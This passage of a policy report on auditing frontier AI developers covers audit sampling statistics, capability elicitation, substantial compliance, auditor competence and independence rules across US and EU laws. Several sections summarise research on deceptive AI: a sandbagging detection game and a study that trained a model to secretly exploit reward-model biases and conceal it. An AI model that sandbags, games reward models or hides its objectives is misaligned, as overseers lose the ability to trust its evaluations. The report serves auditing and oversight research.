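If the auditor finds one late review among 59 entries, the upper limit on the rate of late reviews rises from just under 5 per cent to about 7.8 per cent. The auditor would have needed a sample of 93 to support "under 5 per cent" with one late review. The auditor should also fix the sample size in advance, because adding entries until the result looks acceptable reduces the confidence level below 95 per cent.

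The formula assumes a random sample, so Tarn can't choose the entries. The EU's platform rules prohibit the company from interfering with the sample and require the auditor to justify its size and how it was selected. The sample also has to reflect changes to the service during the year. If Tarn replaced its monitoring software in June, an auditor who looked only at entries from December would learn nothing about the old system.

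A random sample of the log also can't reveal incidents that Tarn never logged. To look for those, the auditor could, for example, choose 59 customer complaints about dangerous answers and check whether each one led to a log entry. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack did something similar when they traced 100 random messages back to the agents' transcripts.

In the percentage, a late review of a harmless false alarm also counts the same as a late review of an attempt to steal the weights. The auditor should therefore separate the most serious incidents from the rest and, if there are only a few dozen, examine all of them.

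### Twelve release decisions

The same reasoning shows why an auditor shouldn't sample Tarn's twelve release decisions. Suppose Tarn released one model without the safety review that its framework requires. An auditor who examines $k$ of the twelve decisions at random has a chance of missing the bad one equal to

$$\frac{12-k}{12}$$

If one of twelve decisions is bad, an auditor who examines six at random has a 50 per cent chance of missing it. Examining eleven still leaves a chance of about 8 per cent, so the auditor has to examine all twelve to be at least 95 per cent sure of finding the bad decision.

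If the auditor examined all twelve decisions made that year and found them clean, the earlier formula does not apply, because it estimates what is in unexamined records and there are none. The upper limit of 22 per cent that it gives for twelve clean decisions would matter only if the auditor wanted to predict how Tarn will make similar decisions in future.

The list of decisions must also be complete. Under the Illinois Act, the framework must cover decisions to release a model and decisions to use one extensively inside the company. Tarn could have twelve public releases and another five models that only its own engineers use. The auditor can look for missing decisions by comparing Tarn's list with its records of computing use.

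### When no success is weak evidence

The same arithmetic can mislead when applied to dangerous capabilities. Suppose an auditor asks Tarn's model 299 times to break into a simulated power company, and it fails every time. The formula seems to show that the model would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time.

An auditor's failed attempts to misuse a model are evidence only about similar attempts. A random sample of log entries represents the rest of the log because the log is a fixed set, but nobody has a list of all possible ways to use a model from which an auditor could draw at random. If the auditor used one poorly written prompt 299 times, all the attempts have the same weakness, and a skilled attacker with a better prompt and some hacking tools might succeed on the first try.

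Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's abilities. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that without effective elicitation, a test can seriously underestimate what a model can do. Testers who refine a prompt over several rounds should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Too much tuning to one test can also distort the results, so a higher score isn't necessarily more accurate.

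This guidance is useful, but it covers only automated tests. It leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of agents that carry out long tasks, and studies of how much a model helps a human user. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, such as what an auditor should conclude from 299 failures.

A recent certification produced a clean result that the formula doesn't fit. CFO Dive reports that an AI product from the accounting firm KPMG went through more than 900 technical tests without revealing any critical or major vulnerability. Putting 900 into the formula gives an upper limit of about 0.3 per cent on the failure rate. But the tests covered chosen scenarios, including attacks and high-risk conversations, so this figure would not describe how often the product fails in ordinary use or under a new kind of attack. The result is still useful because it shows that the product withstood the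 problems the testers thought to try.

Even an accurate success rate can mislead when attackers can keep trying. If a model succeeds in 0.5 per cent of independent attempts, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a chance of at least one success of

$$1 - 0.995^{1000} \approx 0.993$$

or more than 99 per cent. A rate that would be excellent for late incident reviews could be alarming for cyberattacks.

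A failure to find an ability is more informative if the auditor has first tried the same methods on a model known to have the ability but hide it. If the methods don't uncover the ability there, their failure on Tarn's model is very weak evidence that the model lacks it. The auditor should also state how much time, skill and access went into the tests. "We found no sign of this ability in three weeks of testing through the API" is a much narrower claim than "the model cannot do this" and easier to support.

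A compliance auditor may not need the broader claim. If Tarn promised that two specialists would spend a month trying to bring out the ability, the auditor can check whether they did. An adequacy assessment should address whether a month was enough.

### One skipped test

Tarn ran 399 of the 400 safety tests its framework required this year. It skipped the biological test on its most capable model and released the model anyway. Has Tarn substantially complied?

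The auditor first has to find the missing test, and a random sample of 59 tests would miss it about 85 per cent of the time. An auditor who checks every test on the most capable model and samples the rest is certain to find it if the framework makes clear which tests were due.

Tarn would point out that it completed 99.75 per cent of its tests. It would argue that the legislature must have meant to tolerate some failures, because it wrote "substantially complied" instead of "complied". Tarn might add that a strict reading punishes developers for making detailed commitments.

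These are reasonable arguments for overlooking a trivial failure, but a percentage is a poor way to decide whether this one was trivial. The IAASB discusses a company that complied with nine provisions of a law and broke one. It leaves the verdict to the auditor's judgement, and suggests considering the broken provision's significance and its relationship to the others. Auditors may also consider how serious the consequences are and whether the failure was intentional.

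On those factors, Tarn's failure was material. The biological test would have determined whether the model needed extra safeguards, so without it nobody can tell whether Tarn kept its promise about safeguards. The test was also meant for the model most likely to have the dangerous ability. If Tarn skipped it deliberately to meet a launch date, the case for calling the failure material would be stronger.

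Levi and colleagues treat substantial compliance and material deviations as connected. They say the auditor explains deviations if the developer has not substantially complied. Tarn could point out that the Act lists the two as separate items in the report, so perhaps a developer can have a material deviation and still substantially comply. Levi and colleagues' reading is better because many people will see only the published summary, and a finding of substantial compliance would mislead them if the report also described a failure that could change their minds about the developer.

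The EU's platform rules would lead to the same result more directly. The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each obligation, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The materiality threshold still applies to each obligation, so a trivial lapse need not produce a negative conclusion.

Tarn therefore hasn't substantially complied, though different facts could change that. The missing test might not be material if another test had already measured the same ability in the same version and the score was far below the level that requires safeguards. The same could be true if Tarn had only skipped a repeat test on an old and much weaker model. Running the biological test a week after release and getting a low score would be less of an excuse, because Tarn would still have decided to release the model without knowing the result.

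Even if an auditor disagreed and found substantial compliance, Tarn could still face a penalty. The Illinois General Assembly made developers liable for failing to comply with their own frameworks, and left the word "substantially" out of that clause. For a first violation, the Attorney General could seek up to $1 million over the one missing test, depending on the violation's severity. But the Attorney General would have to find out about the missing test, and the Act requires auditors to describe only material deviations. If the auditor decided that the omission was immaterial, the report might not mention it.

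## Auditor competence

Tarn's second auditor had good access and helpful staff to interview but still approved a model that nobody had tested. A better auditor would have compared the date of the biological tests with the date training ended.

Two rates describe an auditor's competence. The detection rate is the share of real violations that the auditor finds, and the false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases in which the auditor reports a violation. Both are needed because an auditor who accused every developer would have a perfect detection rate but be useless. In the first phase of the sandbagging game described earlier, the investigators caught one of the two sandbaggers, a detection rate of 50 per cent, and wrongly accused all three honest models, a false-alarm rate of 100 per cent.

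Suppose 20 of 100 developers have violated their frameworks, and two auditors each examine all 100, wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the compliant ones. The first auditor finds 90 per cent of violations, so it issues 78 clean reports, 2 of which are wrong. The second finds only half, so it issues 86 clean reports, 10 of which are wrong. A clean report from the first auditor therefore lowers the chance that a developer has violated its framework from 20 per cent to about 3 per cent, while one from the second lowers it only to about 12 per cent.

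Nobody can measure these rates unless "violation" has a definite meaning. If experts disagree about whether Tarn broke a vague promise, they can't mark an auditor right or wrong for saying that it did. The rates also vary with the task, since a team that is good at spotting missing signatures may be poor at drawing out a model's knowledge of virology.

Stein and colleagues define competence differently, as an auditor's skills and experience in the kind of audit required, and treat resources, access and independence as separate qualities. Their definition is closer to how legislators use the word. Skills and experience are reasons to expect a good audit, but an auditor with plenty of both can still miss things.

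### Credentials and reputation

A credential shows that someone met an organisation's requirements on a particular date. *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* (Faveri, Auld and Renckens, 2024) gives two early examples: a certificate in AI governance from the International Association of Privacy Professionals and one in algorithm auditing from the International Algorithmic Auditors Association. Both programmes include training in AI audits, so someone who has completed one probably knows what an audit involves, but may never have found a violation that a developer had overlooked or hidden.

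An auditor's reputation tends to reflect only some of the auditor's mistakes. A developer that gets an undeserved bad report will complain immediately, but one that gets an undeserved clean report will either keep quiet or not know that anything is wrong. A careless auditor could therefore work for years without an obvious failure, and a good reputation is better evidence of a low false-alarm rate than of a high detection rate.

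### "Demonstrated competence" in Illinois

The Illinois Act requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The Act names no accrediting body and doesn't specify to whom the auditor must demonstrate competence. In practice, auditors will assess their own competence, and developers will decide whether to accept that assessment.

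The clause about experience concerns the firm's history and doesn't expressly require any of those experts to work on the audit. An accounting firm that hired one safety researcher for a short project in 2026 could therefore argue in 2028 that it qualified.

The Attorney General could challenge the developer's choice of auditor afterwards, because the auditor's report must list the people who worked on it. If none of them had ever tested a frontier model, the state could argue that the developer had not hired the kind of auditor the Act requires. This helps deter absurd choices, but a court would find it much harder to tell a mediocre auditor from a good one using only a list of names.

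For its compliance audits, the U.S. House of Representatives bill uses almost the same words and also leaves the choice to the developer.

### California's two acts

California's SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can become an independent verification organization (IVO).

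An applicant will have to submit its qualifications, the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, information showing that it meets the agency's criteria, and any documents the agency needs to check the application. When writing the criteria, the agency must consider at least whether an IVO can assess an AI system's risks, has enough technical experts, and is independent of the companies it assesses.

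The Act allows officials to verify an applicant's claims about ability but doesn't require them to test that ability. They could confirm that an applicant employs five biologists without learning whether those biologists can find a dangerous capability. The agency may add a practical test, since the listed criteria are only a minimum.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. These must take account of poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, false statements in applications or audit reports, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence. Missing a serious violation could cast such doubt, but someone would first have to discover the violation. After its first year, each IVO will report annually on its methods and any changes to the information in its application.

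An earlier draft of the act gave the state a bigger role, through a seven-member commission that would have written standards for AI audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) records the California Chamber of Commerce's objection that no seven people could have the necessary expertise across so many industries. The final act drops the commission and requires the agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The objection was fair, and it applies to any official who has to decide whether an auditor is competent.

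AB 1405, the companion act, sets up a public registry. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit is one that assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. An auditor must file:

- its business name and contact details;
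- the California laws under which it carries out audits;
- any certifications or accreditations it holds;
- a description of its services in no more than 500 words;
- a standard operating procedure that names the standards it applies and gives the basis for any claims about how accurate, reliable or valid its methods are.

The item about accuracy comes closest to evidence of competence, because an auditor that advertised a 90 per cent detection rate would have to explain where the figure came from. But an auditor could avoid this by making no such claim, so the rule could encourage auditors to say less about how well their methods work.

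Registration doesn't involve an exam, and the website must state that registration isn't a state endorsement. However, the Act requires registered auditors to assign a team whose members "collectively possess" the necessary knowledge and skills, including any specialist expertise. This is sensible because no single person is likely to understand both internal controls and virology. Officials would enforce the standard mainly after complaints. Members of the public can report misconduct online, and auditors may not retaliate against employees who do so. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, but first gets written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

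The Act deems licensed accountants to meet its competence rules if they follow their own professional standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. Those standards also require competence, but a board that regulates accountancy would decide whether an accountant was competent to audit a frontier model.

### Accreditation and licensing

Under the New York State Assembly bill, a developer could hire any verifier until the end of 2028, as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. From 1 January 2029, it could use only verifiers accredited by a state office. Accreditation would require enough expertise in both corporate compliance and the technical safety of frontier models, which is a better description of the job than the one in Illinois. The office would have to adopt detailed rules by 1 July 2028, and those rules would determine whether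 applicants had to prove their expertise or only describe it.

The FRONTIER Act would have the most demanding entry rules, but only for the IVOs that judge whether very large developers' safeguards are good enough. An applicant would have to submit a plan covering its assessment methods, its staff's technical qualifications, its subcontractors, and how it would keep up with new technology and get developers to correct weaknesses. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could grant a licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate. Expert panels could advise on particular catastrophic risks.

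All this concerns a plan, which a firm can write well and carry out badly. The bill partly addresses that through its rules for revoking licences, the only ones in these American laws and bills that expressly depend on results. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

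This rule would penalize IVOs for missed weaknesses but not for false alarms. An IVO worried about its licence could list every weakness it could imagine and recommend a correction for each. Its detection rate would be high, but developers would waste a lot of effort on problems that didn't exist. The Under Secretary could discourage this by ordering another IVO to repeat some of the assessments and comparing the results.

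The Under Secretary would need capable staff to do any of this. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the Under Secretary's other duties, including setting minimum requirements for frameworks, defining substantial modifications and handling incident reports. If the staff couldn't tell a good plan from a bad one, a licence would show little more than that the applicant had completed the paperwork.

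### Europe's experts and notified bodies

To find outside experts to evaluate a general-purpose model, the European Commission normally publishes a call for expressions of interest that contains the selection criteria. It can put suitable applicants on a standing list and later appoint experts from it without another selection procedure. It can also appoint members of the AI Act's scientific panel directly.

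The regulation covers experts' independence and data security in much more detail than their skill. It lists shared ownership, past contracts and security protocols as factors to consider, but leaves the assessment of technical ability to the call. A developer that thinks an expert is unqualified can submit reasoned objections, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objections clearly prove this. The listed grounds for ending an appointment do not include poor work in itself.

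Notified bodies check some high-risk AI systems before sale. To become one, an organisation applies to a national authority. The AI Act requires notified bodies to have permanent access to staff with knowledge and experience of the relevant kinds of AI, data and computing. An applicant can submit a certificate from its country's accreditation body or, if it has no certificate, other documents showing that it meets the requirements. The authority mostly checks the applicant's organisation and staffing.

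### ISO/IEC 42006

ISO/IEC 42006:2025, the standard for bodies that certify how companies manage their AI, adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. The general standard requires a competent evaluator to watch a new auditor carry out an audit as part of the first assessment of that auditor's competence.

Watching an auditor work is better evidence of ability than reading a CV, because the evaluator can see whether the auditor asks for the original records or accepts a summary. But the evaluator usually doesn't know whether the company being audited has a hidden violation, so an auditor who misses one still passes if the evaluator misses it too. The standard concerns management systems, so an auditing body that meets it may never have tested a frontier model.

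| Scheme | Who decides whether the auditor is competent | Does it test ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | The developer, subject to later challenge | No |
| California SB 813 | State agency | Not required; officials check claims and could add a test |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody at entry; officials can act on complaints | No; it records claims |
| New York bill | State office, from 2029 | Depends on the regulations |
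| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | The developer | No |
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment | Under Secretary | Not at entry; bad results can later cost an IVO its licence |
| EU experts | European Commission | Depends on each call |
| EU notified bodies | National authorities | Mostly a check of staff and documents |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The certification body and whoever accredits it | Partly, through observed audits |

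None of these schemes requires an auditor to find violations that somebody else has planted.

### An objective hidden on purpose

In the Anthropic-led study *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a secret goal, then asked teams who didn't know the goal to investigate the model.

The goal involved reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The model also began to exploit biases it had seen only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned the general goal of getting high scores from reward models, not just the specific behaviors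 it was trained on.

Four teams examined a model for worrying behaviour and its cause. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the goal behind the behaviour. The fourth could only query the model through an API and did not find it.

The successful teams searched the training data, used prompts designed to elicit revealing responses, and examined the model's activations with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into simpler patterns, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. An auditor can look for patterns that appear when the model behaves strangely, then search for training documents that produce the same patterns.

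In the exercise, the organisers knew the right answer and the investigators didn't, so it measured whether people could find the problem, regardless of what certificates they held. No scheme in the table has either of these features.

The experiment doesn't show that the three successful teams were more skilled than the fourth, because the fourth also had the least access. If the teams had swapped places, the one with the least access might still have failed. The experiment also doesn't show which kind of access was decisive, because the fourth team had neither the weights nor the training data.

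Separating skill from access would require each team to work at more than one level of access. Suppose two teams each investigate ten models with full access and ten different ones through an API, and the organisers assign the models at random:

| | Full access | API only |
|---|---|---|
| Team A finds | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Team B finds | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Team A finds two more than Team B at both access levels, which suggests a difference in skill. Both teams find four more with full access, which suggests that access also helps. An observer who saw only Team A's result with full access and Team B's result with limited access could not tell how much of the gap of six came from skill and how much from access.

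A regulator licensing auditors could test every applicant with the access that the law would give them in a real audit. The scores would then reflect differences in skill under the conditions licensed auditors work in.

### A proficiency test for compliance auditors

A compliance auditor also has to find faults in records. A regulator could test this skill by inventing a developer much like Tarn, writing its framework, and producing a year's worth of test results, release decisions and incident logs. The records would show the developer keeping ten of the framework's commitments and breaking another ten. The planted violations might include a missing signature and two extra weeks of training under the same product name.

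The number of planted violations matters a lot. With only one, an auditor who finds half of all violations passes half the time. With ten and a pass mark of eight, that auditor's chance of passing falls to

$$\frac{\binom{10}{8} + \binom{10}{9} + \binom{10}{10}}{2^{10}} = \frac{56}{1024} \approx 0.055$$

if the auditor's chances on each violation are independent. An auditor who finds 90 per cent passes about 93 per cent of the time. The 2025 exercise used a single model with a single secret goal, so even without the difference in access it would have been a poor way to rank the teams.

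The ten commitments that the invented developer kept are just as important, because they show whether an applicant raises false alarms. If applicants could wrongly report no more than two of these as broken, an applicant who reported every commitment as broken would fail. The 2025 exercise couldn't measure false alarms because it had no fault-free model for comparison.

For the technical part, a regulator could use models with hidden behaviours, like the 56 that Sheshadri and colleagues trained for AuditBench, plus some ordinary ones. It would have to make new models regularly, or applicants could learn the answers.

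Testing audit firms on invented records with planted violations would have limits. Firms would send their best people, who might then be too busy to work on real audits, so the licence should require firms to staff audits with people who passed. The test would also cover only faults its designers had thought of, and a developer trying to deceive its auditor might be more inventive. Even so, a firm that missed half the violations in these tidy records would be unlikely to do better at a real company.

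Neither SB 813 nor the FRONTIER Act mentions such a test, but both give officials enough discretion over the application process to require one.

### How many auditors there are

In 2024, Stein and colleagues estimated how many staff a public body would need to audit advanced AI. They looked at how many people worked on audits at American public bodies in other industries, then scaled the numbers to an AI industry worth $25 billion.

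| Field | Audit staff at the public body | Scaled to the AI industry of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Securities | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio-frequency devices | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Accounting | Under 30 | Under 30 |

Stein and colleagues concluded that a public body in a jurisdiction like the United States could need hundreds of audit staff if AI remained a high-risk industry with few developers. They assumed that investigating a single threat might take up to a dozen auditors. They called the figures rough and acknowledged that an industry's size doesn't necessarily determine how many audits it needs. For example, if AI revenue quadrupled while the number of developers stayed the same, scaling staff with revenue would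 quadruple the number of auditors with little justification.

The estimate of hundreds also assumes that officials do much of the auditing themselves. Under an arrangement like the Illinois one, private auditors do it. The closest comparisons are accounting and radio-frequency devices, where the public body needs fewer than 30 people. These figures exclude staff at the private firms.

Opponents of AB 1405, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet, described the AI auditing ecosystem as "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They had an interest in saying so, but few organisations have in fact examined frontier developers from the inside recently. These are mainly OpenAI's four embedded assessors, one of which, METR, also has a team inside Anthropic.

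The list shows only those whom two developers chose to admit, so it doesn't count everyone who could do the work. Large accounting and cybersecurity firms could already handle much of a compliance audit. The FRONTIER Act would provide a better count by requiring Congress's Government Accountability Office to report every year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity and the barriers facing new ones.

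The shortage may also be smaller in absolute terms than it sounds. If ten developers each needed a team of eight for half of each year, they would need 40 person-years of work annually. But some of that work would require rare skills that developers are also eager to hire. Demand may soon grow as well. MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, predicting that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit".

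### Strict entry rules and the race to the bottom

If only three or four organisations can do this work, strict entry rules might leave developers with nobody to hire. Any auditors that did qualify could charge what they liked and take months to start. A developer might then break the law simply because it couldn't find an auditor in time. The New York bill has this problem because from 2029 developers could use only accredited verifiers, even during a shortage. After its deadline for writing the rules, the state office would have just six months to accredit enough verifiers.

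Without such rules, according to Faveri and colleagues, training and certification programmes can end up competing for customers in the easiest way, by becoming cheaper and quicker. Standards then fall, and buyers learn less and less from the certificates. Faveri and colleagues want governments to set minimum requirements for training and credentials so that competition can't push quality below a certain level.

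The Foundation for American Innovation is more optimistic about competition, at least under the FRONTIER Act. It argues that IVOs would build track records, that developers would avoid slow or incompetent ones, and that the threat of losing a licence would keep the rest careful. This is convincing about speed, which a developer can easily observe, but much less so about detection, because a developer may never find out what its auditor missed, and one with something to hide would not want to. The threat of losing a licence is the stronger part of the argument, but it requires a licensing system.

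The two dangers are not equally bad. Suppose ten developers have each broken one commitment. Under lax rules, all ten find an auditor, but the auditors detect only half of the violations. Under strict rules, the few qualified auditors have time for only six developers, but detect 90 per cent:

| | Violations found | Mistaken clean reports | Developers with no audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax rules | 5 | 5 | 0 |
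| Strict rules | 5.4 on average | 0.6 on average | 4 |

The two systems find about the same number of violations. But under the lax rules, five developers can publish a clean report they don't deserve. Under the strict rules, everybody can see which four developers haven't had an audit, and a regulator can look at them more closely, so a temporary shortage of audits is easier to deal with than false reassurance.

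Under the FRONTIER Act, an early shortage of IVOs would delay the duty to hire one instead of putting developers in breach. That is fair to developers, but nobody would have to assess whether their safeguards are adequate in the meantime. Phasing in the rules, as the New York bill would, allows audits to begin sooner. The early audits may be poor, so their reports should at least state that no official had checked the auditor's competence.

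Governments can also increase the supply of qualified auditors without lowering the standard. Anthropic has proposed public or pooled funding for evaluators and help for new organisations, alongside a possible licensing system. IVOs under the FRONTIER Act could subcontract specialist work, so a firm skilled in auditing controls could hire a biology laboratory for the virology tests while remaining responsible for the whole assessment.

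A proficiency test might make it easier for some firms to enter the market. Rules based on credentials and years of experience favour established companies, and very few people have years of experience in auditing frontier models. With a test, a new team of six with no certificates could get a licence by finding nine of ten planted violations, while a well-known firm that found only four would have to retake it.

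## Auditor independence

Independence is freedom from interests that could bias an auditor's findings. For example, an auditor that finds nine violations may report only seven if the developer will decide next year whether to hire it again. Independence depends on the auditor's circumstances, not its character, so even an honest auditor lacks independence if it owns shares in the developer. Nor does independence guarantee careful work. PwC's *Overseeing the external auditors*, a guide from one of the largest accounting firms, calls for independence "both in fact and appearance". Appearance matters because readers of a report can find out who paid the auditor but not what the auditor was thinking.

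An auditor can depend on a developer in four ways:

- *Financial dependence.* The auditor gains or loses money according to how the developer does or what the report concludes. Owning Tarn shares would count, and so would a bonus for a clean report.
- *Career dependence.* The people doing the audit used to work for the developer, or hope to.
- *Informational dependence.* The auditor needs something that only the developer can supply, such as early access to its models, and the developer could withhold it after a bad report.
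- *Selection dependence.* The developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year.

An auditor's interests can also bias its findings against the developer. An auditor that earns most of its income from Tarn's main competitor might be too harsh on Tarn, and any firm that sells audits benefits when officials believe developers need more of them. In 2025 the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the sponsor of SB 813, Fathom, hoped to become one of the private certifying bodies the bill, as then written, would have created. Most of the rules below cover only ties to the company under audit.

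### What the rules cover

The Illinois Act's rules on auditor independence mainly concern money. A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it may not make the auditor's fee depend on the results. The bar on financial interests applies to the "third party", which most naturally means the audit firm. Suppose the firm owns no shares in the developer but its lead auditor owns $2 million of them. A court might extend the bar to that auditor, but the Act expressly requires only that the report disclose the conflict. The Act also has no rule about employment, so the lead auditor could take a job with the developer days after signing the report.

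California's AB 1405 is much broader. In the text CalMatters published, a registered auditor may not do an audit if it has any financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It also may not audit a system or process it helped build. Nobody may seek or accept a job with the audited company while working on the audit. A former employee who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. A biologist who ran Tarn's virology tests would therefore have to wait, but a former Tarn salesperson would not.

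Earlier versions of AB 1405 also barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. In 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described amendments that would "further restrict the revolving door", but the final act omits the 12-month bar. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead of the act's. The act concerns compliance with state law, presumably California's, so an audit done for Illinois might fall outside it.

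The final text of SB 813, the California act on independent verification organizations (IVOs), requires officials to consider whether an IVO has any "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. This could apply to an evaluator that can't run its tests without the developer's computers. An IVO may charge market rates, but not a fee that depends on its findings, and each year it must report relevant changes in its funding.

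The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026) also bans result-based pay. Its ban on mutual financial stakes appears only in the clause covering the years before 2029. After that, a state office would accredit verifiers partly on their ability to deal with conflicts of interest, and would presumably keep some such ban. The office could also bar a verifier's employees from working for any frontier developer for a period after they leave the verifier. The bill doesn't require this restriction or set its length.

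Article 3 of the European Commission's regulation applies to the outside experts the Commission appoints to evaluate general-purpose models. Officials must consider whether an expert shares ownership, governance, management, staff or resources with any developer, and whether the expert has had contracts with that developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. They must also consider whether the expert has worked for the Commission before, presumably because an expert can come to depend on the regulator too.

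| Rule | Financial | Career | Informational | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Bars mutual interests and result-based pay | Disclosure of conflicts only | Right to necessary materials | Developer chooses |
| California AB 1405 | Bars interests likely to impair independence | 12-month wait for some former staff; no job-seeking during the audit | Perhaps, as an "other" relationship | Developer chooses |
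| California SB 813 | Market-rate fees that don't depend on results | Not expressly | Considers operational dependence | Developer chooses |
| New York bill | Bars result-based pay, and mutual stakes until 2029 | State office may restrict later jobs | State office sets the level of access | Developer chooses, from an accredited list after 2028 |
| EU regulation, Article 3 | Considers ownership, resources and contracts | Considers shared staff and past contracts | Commission can order access | Commission chooses |

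### The criticism of the European draft

In April 2026, Uuk criticised the draft of Article 3 on behalf of the Future of Life Institute. The draft's list of relationships left out research funding, computing access, advisory board seats and institutional dependence. Officials only had to take the listed factors into account, and experts did not have to declare their conflicts of interest.

Uuk compared the draft with the rules of two other EU bodies. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. Its rules also cover consultancy and strategic advice, even if unpaid and without a formal contract. The European Food Safety Authority makes experts declare their interests from the previous five years, including investments, research funding and patents. Both agencies publish their experts' declarations.

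The comparison shows that stricter rules can work, but both agencies draw on much larger and older professions. Uuk acknowledged this and proposed phasing in the restrictions. Until 2 August 2028, people could move directly from a developer to evaluating models if they kept no ties to any developer. After that date, a conflict of interest with any developer in the previous 12 months would exclude an expert. For the two years before those 12 months, officials would consider only ties to the developer under evaluation.

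Under this plan, an engineer who left Tarn in June 2028 could evaluate Tarn's model that July. One who left in June 2029 would have to wait until June 2030, and officials would still consider the old job in any evaluation of Tarn until June 2032. The early phase is too generous in one respect, because the first engineer might judge tests she had designed. California's ban on auditing one's own work would prevent that without excluding her from everything else.

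Uuk also wanted to bar experts from working for any developer for 12 months after an evaluation, so that they would not write a favourable report in the hope of a job.

The final regulation, which the European Commission adopted in July, fixed one of these problems by requiring every appointed expert to make a declaration of interest. It also allows the Commission to end an appointment if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, though Uuk wanted termination to be compulsory. The regulation still lists the factors only as things to consider, and the list doesn't mention research funding or advisory boards, though officials could read "resources" broadly enough to include free computing.

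The regulation does not restrict the later jobs of the Commission's own evaluators. It does have a disclosure rule for the outside lawyers and technical experts whom a developer hires to read the Commission's confidential case file. They must inform the Commission if they join the developer or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation. This rule is meant to protect secrets, but a similar duty for the Commission's evaluators would add very little burden.

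### The argument about client-paid auditors

Every American rule in the table leaves the choice of auditor to the developer. The argument that this makes reports too favourable has four premises:

1. The developer chooses its auditor, pays it and can replace it.
2. The developer is better off with a favourable report.
3. The developer can tell roughly which auditors will be lenient.
4. Leniency gains an auditor more in future work than it costs in penalties and lost reputation.

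If all four hold, auditors will tend to report more favourably than the evidence justifies, even if none of them takes a bribe or deliberately lies. Strict auditors lose clients, so after a few years most of the remaining auditors are lenient.

The fourth premise is the most debatable. Suppose an auditor earns a profit of $200,000 a year from Tarn, and an honest adverse report would lower its chance of keeping the work for the next five years from 90 to 50 per cent. Honesty then costs it 40 per cent of $1 million, or $400,000. If a false clean report has a 5 per cent chance of discovery, the auditor has a financial reason to be honest only if discovery would cost it more than

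$$\frac{\$400{,}000}{0.05} = \$8 \text{ million}$$

A large accounting firm could easily lose $8 million in other business after a scandal. A small firm with two clients might not have that much to lose, and the Illinois Act sets no penalties for auditors. Raising the chance of discovery to 20 per cent would lower the loss needed for deterrence to $2 million.

The bans on result-based pay prevent Tarn from offering $400,000 for a clean report, but they don't prevent it from rehiring only auditors who write clean reports. Company auditing tries to weaken the link between clean reports and rehiring by taking the choice of auditor away from the managers whose work is under audit. PwC explains that a committee of the board appoints the auditor. The Illinois Act does not specify who at the developer chooses the auditor, so it could be the head of safety whose signature the auditor will check.

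AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead of letting them choose their own auditors. An insurer risks its own capital, so it has a strong reason to discover what could go wrong. This works best for losses the insurer could pay, because once a catastrophe is large enough to bankrupt it, any further damage costs it nothing more. An insurer also has little reason to care whether Tarn followed its published framework, unless a breach makes a claim more likely.

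### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution audits. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996, certain industrial plants there had been required to hire private auditors to measure their pollution three times a year. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

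The sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
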